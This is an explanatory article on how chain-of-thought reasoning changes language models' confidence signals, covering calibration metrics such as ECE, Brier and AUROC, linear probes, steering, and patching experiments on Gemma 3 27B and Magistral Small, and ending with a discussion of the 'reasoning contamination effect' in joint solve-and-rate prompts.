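# How chain-of-thought reasoning distorts a language model's internal confidence signals

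## The signals of a model's confidence and how they are scored

Chain-of-thought reasoning is the practice of having a language model write out intermediate steps before its final answer. It began as a prompting technique, and developers now train many models to do it without being prompted. A separate field of research studies how well confidence estimates, drawn from a model's outputs or internal values, predict whether an answer is right. People who build on language models use these estimates to decide which answers to check, when to look something up and when the model should decline to answer. Reasoning usually raises accuracy, but it also changes the text and internal state from which every confidence estimate comes. Whether the estimates get better or worse depends on the type of estimate and how it is scored.

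### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. When a setting called temperature is zero, the program always picks the most probable token. When it is one, the program draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

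The model processes text through a stack of layers, a few dozen in models of moderate size. At each layer, every token so far has a hidden state, a vector that is typically several thousand numbers long. Each layer updates a token's state using that state and those of earlier tokens, and the model turns the final state into probabilities for the next token. Once written, a reasoning trace is therefore input like any other text, and the model can use it in everything it computes afterwards.

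A user can get a chain of thought from an ordinary model by asking for a step-by-step solution. A reasoning model writes a long one without being asked, because its developers trained it to.

### Five signals

The most direct signal is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, a study of models that take images as well as text, give the usual formula for an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens:

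$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Here $x$ stands for everything before the answer, including any reasoning trace. The product shrinks with every extra token, so researchers often average the log probabilities instead. A related measure is entropy, $-\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$, which sums over all tokens $v$ that could come next. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Both quantities depend on wording as much as on truth. A model that is certain which president is the answer may still divide its probability between "Washington" and a longer version of the same name. Reasoning also affects both quantities. Welch and colleagues found that answer probabilities rise once the trace implies an answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

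One can also show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability of "yes" as a share of the probability of "yes" and "no" together:

$$P_{\text{yes}} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) used a version with the options "True" and "False" and called the result P(True).

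Stated confidence is simpler to obtain. The user asks how sure the model is, and the model writes a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain". The model generates this reply token by token, like any other text, so it need not match the other signals.

Agreement is the share of $K$ sampled answers to the same question that match the most common answer. If a model works through a problem ten times and gets 12 on five runs, 15 on three and 20 on two, agreement is 0.5, even if the model gave its answer tokens a probability near 1 on every run.

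The fifth signal comes from a linear probe. A researcher runs the model on many questions with known answers, records the hidden state $h$ at a chosen token and layer, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ that predict whether the answer is right. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, uses the common form

$$P(\text{correct} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

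where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe is the researcher's instrument. Its success means that the hidden state contains information about correctness in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

| Signal | What the researcher reads | Where it comes from | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability, entropy | Probabilities at the answer tokens | Output probabilities | Token probabilities |
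| Probability of "yes" | Probabilities at the reply to a follow-up question | Output probabilities | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase | Output text | Text only |
| Agreement | Several complete answers | Output text | Text only, many runs |
| Linear probe | Hidden states | Inside the model | Model weights and labelled questions |

Strictly speaking, only the probe reads the model's internal states. Token probabilities are part of the model's output, but chat users never see them, and many papers group them with hidden states as "white-box" signals. Outsiders can often see only the text that a proprietary model produces, so nearly all evidence about hidden states comes from models with published weights.

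### Confidence before and after answering

"Can I solve this?" and "Is this answer right?" are different questions, and a model can give different correct replies to them. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the difference as two conditional probabilities. With $x$ for the question, $z$ for the reasoning trace, $\hat{y}$ for the answer and $c = 1$ for a correct answer, they are

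$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

If a model solves a problem on seven runs out of ten, the ideal confidence before answering is 0.7 on every run. After a wrong answer, the ideal confidence is close to 0. A change in confidence from before the answer to after it is therefore not in itself a sign of distortion, and a method that always returned the same number at both points would fail to use what the model had just written.

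In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues measured two kinds of confidence. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a finished answer being correct. P(IK) is the probability that "I know" the answer, which they trained an additional output on the model to predict, using 30 sampled answers per question to estimate the true success rate. Their models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, mostly had not been trained on human feedback. P(True) was well calibrated only when the prompt contained worked examples. Developers now routinely tune models on human ratings of their answers, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this tuning may degrade the calibration of token probabilities so much that a model's stated confidence is better calibrated. Many current models also write a long reasoning trace before answering, and researchers have begun to edit hidden states as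 well as read them.

Experiments on reasoning and confidence measure at different points, so their results are harder to combine than their similar terms suggest. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, use a joint prompt that tells the model to rate its confidence first and then solve the problem. They read the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, when the model has been told to solve the problem but has not yet written a step. They find that the confidence and accuracy directions oppose each other under this prompt. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, ask for confidence after the answer and suppress reasoning in their main experiments.

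When the confidence rating comes after the answer, it can, for example, follow in the same response, or the researcher can paste the answer into a fresh prompt and ask for the rating there. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares two arrangements, with the same answer in the assistant's message in one and in the user's message in the other.

### Calibration and discrimination

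*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a confidence signal as calibrated if, among all answers with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct. For example, of 100 answers rated 0.8, 80 should be right. Discrimination is the signal's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever the absolute numbers.

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there, and weights each gap by the number of answers in the bin:

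$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both measures. Researchers usually report discrimination as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means a perfect ranking.

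Suppose a model gives ten answers, six of them right, and confidence is grouped into bins of width 0.1. If the model rates every answer 0.95, all ten fall into one bin with accuracy 0.6 and average confidence 0.95, so ECE is 0.35. AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer ties with every wrong one. If the model instead rates the six right answers 0.95 and the four wrong ones 0.85, the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.05 in the upper bin and 0.85 in the lower one. ECE is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37, and AUROC is 1. The table adds a model that rates everything 0.6.

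| Ratings of six right and four wrong answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for all | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 if right, 0.85 if wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 0.60 for all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

ECE gives the worst score to the only set of ratings that separates right answers from wrong ones, and a perfect score to a model that always reports its average accuracy. Finlay and colleagues warn of this case, and *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same objection. The Brier score measures both properties, but it also scores the uninformative 0.6 as better here because the informative ratings are far too high. Someone who noticed the pattern could correct those ratings by mapping 0.95 to 1 and 0.85 to 0, which would give a Brier score of 0, but no rescaling would make it possible to rank the answers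 using ten identical ratings.

ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. With bins of width 0.2, the second set of ratings falls into a single bin and its ECE drops from 0.37 to 0.31. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning underestimates the true error. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

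For these reasons Welch and colleagues rely mainly on a ranking measure, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). They discard a model's answers in order, starting with the least confident, and track the error rate among the rest. PRR is the improvement over discarding at random, divided by the improvement a perfect ranking would give, so a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. They chose it because it is largely insensitive to overall accuracy, which reasoning tends to change.

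Measurements of recent models also show that calibration and discrimination can change separately. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate their confidence as a percentage before solving each problem with a chain of thought, then showed them their answer and asked again. On 400 logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's ratings came closer to its accuracy (ECE fell from 0.483 to 0.286) but hardly improved at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC rose from 0.679 to 0.690). Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.500 to 0.791 on 500 mathematics problems. On the logic puzzles, its ECE worsened from 0.341 to 0.472, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695, though the confidence intervals for AUROC overlap. Neither model changed much on trivia questions. The design cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models can use both the reasoning and the answer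 when they give the second rating.

Confidence estimates from hidden states also tend to improve after the model has written its response. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a small network that used Qwen3-8B's hidden states after the response had a much lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the version that used only the prompt. The later estimate was available after tens to hundreds of seconds, compared with 25 to 44 milliseconds for the earlier one.

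### Directions, steering and cosine similarity

The weight vector $w$ of a probe defines a direction in the space of hidden states. The further a state lies along this direction, the higher the predicted chance of a right answer. Another way to find a direction is to average the hidden states in each of two groups, such as cases of high and low stated confidence, and subtract one average from the other.

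Neither method shows that the model makes any use of the direction. To test this, researchers add the vector to the hidden states while the model generates text, a technique called steering:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \hat{v}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and a negative value steers in the opposite direction. Miao and Ungar built their vector by asking a model the same questions under 11 prompts that called for different levels of confidence, then contrasting the high and low ratings within each question so that differences in difficulty would cancel out. On mathematics problems, steering raised Mistral-7B's mean stated confidence from 64.7% to 99.0% at $\alpha = 0.75$ and lowered it to 23.1% at $\alpha = -0.75$.

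Kumaran and colleagues could decode correctness in Gemma 3 27B with probes even at token positions where steering had no effect on stated confidence. A good probe result alone therefore doesn't show that the information affects the model's reply.

To compare two directions $a$ and $b$, researchers compute the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means that two directions coincide, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are opposite. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A value near zero is therefore what unrelated directions would produce, and a clearly negative one needs an explanation. The cosine also depends on the method used to find the directions. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, Miao and Ungar report a cosine below 0.04 between the probe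 directions for accuracy and stated confidence, but up to 0.26 between directions found by subtracting averages, when the prompt asked for confidence alone.

### Three kinds of distortion

The claim that reasoning distorts confidence can mean several things, which differ in how one detects them and in what would repair them.

The mildest distortion is a shift in level, where all ratings move up or down but keep their order, so ECE changes and AUROC does not. A correction fitted on past answers can undo most of this shift. Guo and colleagues popularised one called temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single constant before turning them into probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities of a model tuned on human feedback seemed badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations.

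A signal can also lose information about correctness. If reasoning drives the answer-token probability close to 1 for both right and wrong answers, AUROC and PRR fall, and rescaling the signal cannot restore the ranking. A drop in AUROC alone doesn't establish this loss, because reasoning also changes which answers are wrong. If it removes the mistakes that were easy to spot, the remaining ones may be harder to tell from correct answers, and AUROC can drop even though the signal works as it did before.

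In the last case, the hidden states still carry information about whether an answer is correct, but the stated confidence no longer reflects it. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum ratings on more than 90% of questions when simply asked for a percentage. These ratings ranked answers hardly better than chance, while linear probes reached an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8 on the same questions. Kale found a similar gap in five open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. For confidence after answering, the best probe's ECE was lower than the stated rating's by 0.18 on logic questions and 0.06 on mathematics questions. Its AUROC was higher by 0.15 on logic and 0.07 on mathematics.

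Part of any gap between the probe's estimate and the model's stated confidence is expected, because the researcher trains the probe on right and wrong answers to the same kind of questions, while the model gets no comparable training before it states a number. The gap is evidence that reasoning contributes to it only if it is larger with a chain of thought than without one, in the same model and on the same questions.

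## How a stated confidence is computed inside the model

A chain of thought can distort a stated confidence only if it affects what the model uses to produce the number. Until recently, researchers did not agree on what that was, as *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) pointed out. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since traced where the number comes from in several open-weight models.

Researchers have tested two hypotheses about how a model computes the confidence it states. According to the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes its confidence only when the prompt asks for a rating, by looking back at the question and the answer. According to the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model evaluates the answer as it produces it, stores the result in its hidden states and reads it back when asked. If the just-in-time hypothesis is right, a model that had written a reasoning trace could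 reassess the whole text when it gives its rating. Under cached retrieval, the trace would have had most of its influence by the time the answer was complete.

### Following a rating through Gemma 3 27B

Most of the experiments use Gemma 3 27B, Google DeepMind's 62-layer model, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The model first answered the questions. The researchers then placed each question and answer in a new prompt, followed by a newline and a request to pick, without any reasoning, one of ten confidence ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

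A token's hidden state can draw only on earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the newline after the answer can't reflect the later request for a rating. If it still influences the rating, the model must have stored something useful there before the request appeared. Kumaran and colleagues compared the newline with the token right after it, which served as a control, and with the colon after which the model writes its rating.

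The researchers first steered the model with a vector. To build it, they averaged the hidden states for 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not just separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the vector at the newline raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the strongest effect at layers 21 to 25. At the colon before the rating, the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35, which fits a signal that forms at the newline and then moves to the colon. Steering had no effect at the control token or at the last token before the model began its answer.

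Patching tests whether a single hidden state is enough to restore a rating. The researchers took 200 questions on which Gemma was confident and replaced the input vectors of the answer tokens with averages from other questions. Gemma's ratings dropped to the lowest category. They then copied one hidden state from the undisturbed run into the disturbed one and measured how much of the confidence $M$ came back:

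$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token recovered none. Restoring the colon in late layers recovered almost all of it, but this is less informative because the model converts the colon's state directly into the rating.

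Noising, the reverse test, replaces a hidden state with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases to check whether the confidence ratings depend on the original state. Noising the newline or the colon partly disrupted the ratings, but noising the control token did not.

These results could also arise if the newline stored the content of the answer and the model computed its confidence from that. Kumaran and colleagues therefore swapped newline states between different questions of similar length. When a question with a high confidence rating received the state from one with a low rating, its rating fell. Ratings rose when the swap went the other way, and swaps between questions with similar ratings had smaller effects. The newline therefore carries information about confidence that transfers from one question to another.

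The last method, attention blocking, traces how information moves between token positions. Attention lets a token take in information from earlier tokens, and researchers can switch it off for chosen pairs of tokens. The table shows how often this changed the rating. The short prompt is a request for a digit from 0 to 9, while the long one lists the ten categories.

| Prompt | Blocked link | Ratings that changed |
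|---|---|---|
| Short | Colon reading the control token | about 10% |
| Short | Colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| Short | Colon reading the newline | about 21% |
| Short | Newline reading the answer | about 20% |
| Long | Colon reading the newline | no more than in the control |
| Long | All later tokens reading the newline | 20% |
| Long | All later tokens reading the answer | 70% |
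| Long | All later tokens except the newline reading the answer | 40% |

In the short prompt, blocking the newline's access to the answer had the largest effect at layers 22 to 28, and blocking the colon's access to the newline had the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Together with the steering results, this indicates that information moves from the answer tokens to the newline and then to the colon. In the long prompt, cutting the direct link between the newline and the colon had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues think the information can instead pass through the more than one hundred tokens between them.

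The evidence that the model stores an evaluation at the newline is good, since several different interventions support it and the neighbouring token shows none of the effects. The evidence that the rating depends only on this evaluation is much weaker. Almost four in five ratings stayed the same when the direct link was missing, compared with nine in ten in the control. In the long prompt, 40% of ratings changed even though the newline could still attend to the answer, which suggests that later tokens normally attend to the answer too. Some of those tokens come after the request for a rating, so the model may do part of the evaluation after the request. Kumaran and colleagues regard cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism in the settings they studied but do not rule out others.

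### What the stored evaluation contains

The simplest candidate for the stored signal is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues summarised the log probabilities of the answer tokens in six ways, including their mean, their minimum and the value for the first token. They used these summaries to predict the stated confidence, then added the hidden state at the newline to see how much better the prediction became:

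$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{log probabilities}}$$

The six summaries together explained 10% of the variation in ratings ($R^2$). The newline state explained a further 38% at its best layer, so most of the predictable variation comes from something other than answer-token probability.

The average log probability separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones slightly better than the stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. The extra information in the newline state helps predict the confidence the model will state, but only some of it relates to whether the answer is right.

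Kumaran and colleagues connect their results to the distinction in neuroscience between first-order and second-order systems. In a first-order system, the signal that selects an answer also determines the confidence in it. Such a system has no basis for rejecting its chosen answer, because that answer is by definition the one with the most support. A second-order system evaluates the answer separately and can therefore detect an error.

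Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether the newline state supports this kind of error detection. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions and rated its confidence. It was then shown each answer, asked whether it was correct, and allowed to answer again. Gemma judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, log probabilities did not predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence predicted this to some extent (0.74), and a probe on the newline state predicted it much better (0.96).

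In this test, the probe predicted Gemma's verdict, which was usually mistaken when the answer was wrong. A harder test was to predict which revisions would succeed. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the newline probe reached an AUROC of 0.61, while stated confidence and the other outputs did no better than chance. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe reached 0.77 and the outputs 0.57. The hidden states of both models therefore contain some information, missing from the rating, about how to fix an error, though only a little in Gemma.

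Patching gave a clearer result. After the researchers corrupted the answer tokens, restoring the newline at layer 30 was enough to bring back about 74% of Gemma's ability to detect errors. But the newline was not necessary for detecting errors. Noising it alone had no effect, because the last answer token carried much the same information. Noising both did more damage in the middle layers than noising the last answer token alone.

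### Ratings that ignore the answer

A stored evaluation is useful only if it differs between good and bad answers to the same question. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, found that in two smaller models it hardly does. They gave Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B the same question with different answers and recorded the probability of each possible rating. For TriviaQA, the answers came from up to 30 samples of the model's own output. They compared the resulting distributions $P$ and $Q$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

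$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The result is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.693. On all three datasets the values clustered near zero, and comparing right answers with wrong ones gave the same picture.

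Seo and colleagues also replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens, and Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still gave mostly high confidence ratings. Before their proposed corrective training, all three models' ratings distinguished right from wrong answers barely better than chance, with AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin illustrate the problem using an actor's year of birth. A model asked how confident it is that he was born in 1980 answers 90%, and it gives the same answer for 1990. They attribute this to suggestibility, a tendency to accept a claim because it appears in the prompt.

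A simpler explanation may account for part of the result. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that most ratings from models of this size are close to the maximum. A model that rates everything at 95% will produce nearly identical distributions for any two answers, and in that case the low divergence adds little to what the ratings already show.

Other experiments show that confidence ratings can depend strongly on the answer without depending on whether it is true. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, asked Qwen2.5-3B for Henry Feilden's occupation, and it replied "architect". They then replaced this answer with the correct one ("politician"), a synonym ("political leader"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). For many such questions, they measured the gap between the model's raw scores for high and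 low ratings just before it gave its rating.

| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | −8.50 |
| Synonym of the correct answer | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | −8.68 |

The model was confident in the answer it had given. Replacing that answer lowered its confidence by about the same amount in every case, whether the replacement was the correct answer or "board game". The size of the drop does not apply to all questions, because the analysis concentrates on wrong answers for which inserting the correct one sharply reduced confidence. Zhao and colleagues set aside other cases in which the correct answer raised confidence.

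They also looked for the model components that matter most for stated confidence and for retrieving facts. Only about three of the top ten for each task were the same. Miao and Ungar found nearly perpendicular directions for accuracy and stated confidence, which suggests a similar separation.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* provides further evidence that a model's confidence in an answer depends on whose answer it is. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the answer appeared in the user's message and as high as 60% when it appeared in the assistant's. Gemma 3 27B has a milder form of this problem. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues measured how well it tells right answers from wrong ones using $d'$, which is zero when the model can't tell them apart. Gemma's $d'$ was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 when the wrong answers were plausible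 alternatives chosen by the researchers, and 5.08 when they were unrelated to the question.

Gemma 3 27B's ratings therefore depend on the content of the answer. They collapsed when the answer tokens were corrupted, unlike those of the smaller models in the padding test. The models and prompts differ too much between these papers to tell whether size, training or wording explains the difference. The stored-evaluation account describes where Gemma's ratings come from, but a model can produce ratings the same way while storing almost the same evaluation for every answer.

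### When a reasoning trace comes before the answer

Kumaran and colleagues suppressed chain of thought in their main experiments. To check whether their account also holds with it, they repeated most of those experiments on Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral AI with 24 billion parameters and 40 layers. The model answered nearly 5,000 TriviaQA questions step by step, writing up to 1,024 tokens on each. The researchers then gave it a second prompt containing the question, the full trace and the answer, and asked it to rate its confidence without further reasoning. Magistral chose "Almost certain" about 92% of the time, so they kept all the answers with lower ratings and added a random sample of the "Almost certain" ones to reach 3,000 cases.

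Two of the earlier results also held for Magistral. After the researchers corrupted the question, the trace and the answer together, restoring the newline's state recovered a substantial part of the confidence, while restoring the next token's state had no effect. Swapping newline states also moved the ratings in the expected direction. The effect was larger when a low-confidence case received a high-confidence state, perhaps because most of Magistral's ratings were near the top of the scale.

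In the noising experiment, by contrast, disabling the newline had no more effect on Magistral's ratings than disabling the control token, although disabling the colon still disrupted them. Kumaran and colleagues also used probes to predict the later rating from hidden states at ten points along the trace. The predictions improved towards the end of the trace, and at its last token they were about as good as those from the newline. They conclude that the model can take the information directly from the trace when the newline is unavailable.

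This explanation is plausible, especially since error detection in Gemma showed a similar redundancy between the newline and the answer. But the experiments did not test it directly. A direct test would require disabling the newline and the trace together, or blocking the colon's attention to the trace. Probes can also find information that a model never uses, as they did at Gemma's control token.

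The location of the peak is also ambiguous. In the paper's printed example, the model must name a hare's nest, and the last sentence of its trace already gives the answer, "form". The signal at the end of a trace may therefore be the same evaluation of the answer, formed a few tokens earlier because the answer appears there first. If so, the earlier reasoning steps might contribute little to the rating.

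The Magistral results are consistent with the reasoning text also contributing to the confidence rating, but they provide no evidence that it makes the rating worse. Kumaran and colleagues did not have Magistral rate the same answers without the reasoning traces, and their probes predicted the rating, not whether the answer was correct. TriviaQA is also a weak test of any such effect, since most of its questions require recall and little reasoning.

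*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures confidence during reasoning on harder material, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Whenever a model proposed an answer in the middle of its reasoning, the researchers appended a sentence asking for its confidence from 0 to 9 and computed the expected rating from the probabilities of the digits. The confidence directions they extracted for each dataset were very similar within each model, with cosines of at least 0.85, so the models seem to represent confidence during reasoning in much the same way across subjects. The ratings correlated only modestly with whether a model committed to the proposed answer (0.15 overall and 0.22 within a single trace).

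## The reasoning contamination effect in joint solve-and-rate prompts

The experiments on Gemma and Magistral asked for a confidence rating after the model had answered. People also use prompts that ask a model to solve a problem and rate its confidence at the same time. Miao and Ungar, of the University of Pennsylvania, argued in March 2026 that combining these tasks disturbs the model's internal confidence signals. In one 7-billion-parameter model, they found that the directions for stated confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned when the model only had to rate itself, but opposed when it also had to solve the problem. They named this the reasoning contamination effect.

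### The three prompts

The study compares three prompts, which the paper prints in versions for mathematics problems.

| Prompt | What it asks for | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Solve only | A step-by-step solution | "Answer: [your answer]" |
| Rate only | A rating from 0 to 100 of the chance of solving the problem, without solving it | "Confidence:" |
| Joint | The rating first, then a step-by-step solution | "Answer: [your answer]" |

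Miao and Ungar tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, each as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and in a version tuned to follow instructions. They drew questions from MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), TriviaQA and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They measured a model's accuracy on each question as the share of correct answers among 50 sampled at temperature 1.

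They recorded hidden states at every layer, at the last token of the prompt and at the last token the model generated. They used the last prompt token throughout because both positions gave similar steering vectors and the state at the end of the prompt is available before the model writes anything. That state depends only on the prompt, so if a model receives the same prompt 50 times, the state is the same each time and the answers differ only because of the random sampling that follows.

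### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

To find a direction for accuracy, Miao and Ungar fitted a ridge regression to hidden states from the solve-only prompt. This method looks for weights that predict a quantity $y$ with small squared errors, and it penalises large weights:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_i \left(y_i - w^\top h_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the model's accuracy on question $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At layer 21 of 28 in base Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at $r = 0.80$. Right and wrong answers lay 1.88 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. The prompt did not mention confidence, so the hidden states contain information about the model's chances of success even when the model isn't asked for a rating.

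A second probe, the confidence probe, predicted the stated rating from hidden states under the rate-only prompt. On test questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variation in ratings. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

Two directions can have a cosine near zero and still affect a model's behaviour in similar ways. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors built for the same purpose by different methods. In Gemma-3 4B, Gemma-3 12B and Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors found by optimisation were almost perpendicular to those found by subtracting averages, with absolute cosines of at most 0.04, but their effects on the models' behaviour were comparable.

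Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this problem and looked for overlap beyond a single pair of directions. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from the hidden states and fitted another, repeating this until they had ten directions for accuracy and ten for confidence. They then compared the two sets in four ways.

| Check | Result across layers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average angle between the two sets | 76.0° to 79.6° | 79.1° for random sets of the same size |
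| Strongest correlation between combinations of the top five directions in each set | Mostly 0.23 to 0.36, at most 0.40 | None given |
| Share of its $R^2$ the confidence probe keeps without the accuracy directions | 96% to 99% | About 0% without its own directions |
| Share of its $R^2$ the accuracy probe keeps without the confidence directions | 72% to 96% | About 0% without its own directions |
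| $R^2$ when predicting one quantity from the other's directions | At most 0.056 | 0.59 to 0.78 unique to confidence, 0.17 to 0.28 unique to accuracy |

The third and fourth rows belong to the same check. Most of the information about stated confidence clearly lies outside the accuracy directions. It is less certain that most of the information about accuracy lies outside the confidence directions, since the accuracy probe lost more than a quarter of its predictive power at some layers. The accuracy signal was also weaker in these checks than in the main analysis, where the probe explained up to 55% of the variation, so the checks may have missed some of the accuracy information in the hidden states.

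The study's design could also have widened the angle between the two directions. The 11 prompts used to extract Miao and Ungar's steering vector were versions of the rate-only prompt, and all but one had an added note. One note told the model to assume it was probably wrong, and another told it to trust its reasoning. If the confidence probe's data included these notes, the probe could predict ratings well by detecting which note the prompt contained. The notes are unrelated to how hard a question is, so the resulting direction would probably be almost perpendicular to the one for accuracy. According to the appendix, the notes were used only to extract the steering vector, which suggests that the probe's data didn't include them. But it also gives a target range of 95–100% for the prompt with no note, and a probe can't learn much from ratings that hardly vary.

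Studies with other designs have found similar separations. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found a cosine of −0.01 between a probe for correctness and a probe for whether the model would answer or abstain. Along the answer-or-abstain direction, the cases fell into two clusters, and the smaller one held 15.7% of them, close to the 15.3% of questions on which the model abstained. Gemma 3 27B showed the same broad pattern. In their work on error detection, Kumaran and colleagues found a cosine of 0.007 between a probe for Gemma's verdict on its own answer and a probe for how reliably it could retrieve the answer over 20 samples.

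None of these studies compares accuracy with a rating from 0 to 100, but they make it more plausible that a model represents its judgement about an answer and its chance of being right along different directions. That would explain why ratings carry little information about accuracy, but not the negative correlation between them that the contamination effect adds.

### From weak alignment to opposition

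To compare the rate-only and joint prompts, Miao and Ungar switched from probes to differences of means. For each prompt and layer, they computed

$$d_{\text{conf}} = \bar{h}_{\text{high confidence}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low confidence}}, \qquad d_{\text{acc}} = \bar{h}_{\text{high accuracy}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low accuracy}}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state in a group. Under the rate-only prompt, the cosine between the two directions started near zero in the early layers and reached 0.26 at layer 21. Under the joint prompt it was negative at all layers and reached −0.63 at layer 15.

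A cosine of −0.63 corresponds to an angle of about 129°, so the confidence and accuracy directions are strongly but only partly opposed; exactly opposite directions would be 180° apart. Moving a hidden state one unit along the confidence direction moves it 0.63 units backwards along the accuracy direction. The rest of the movement is perpendicular to the accuracy direction and does not affect accuracy as measured by that direction.

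A value this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it is hard to say how unlikely, because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. In the overlap checks, the hidden states had several thousand dimensions, but 200 components held more than 96% of the variance. Differences of means tend to point along the directions with the most variance, so even unrelated differences can have larger cosines than random vectors would. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the cosine would give a proper baseline, but the paper doesn't report one.

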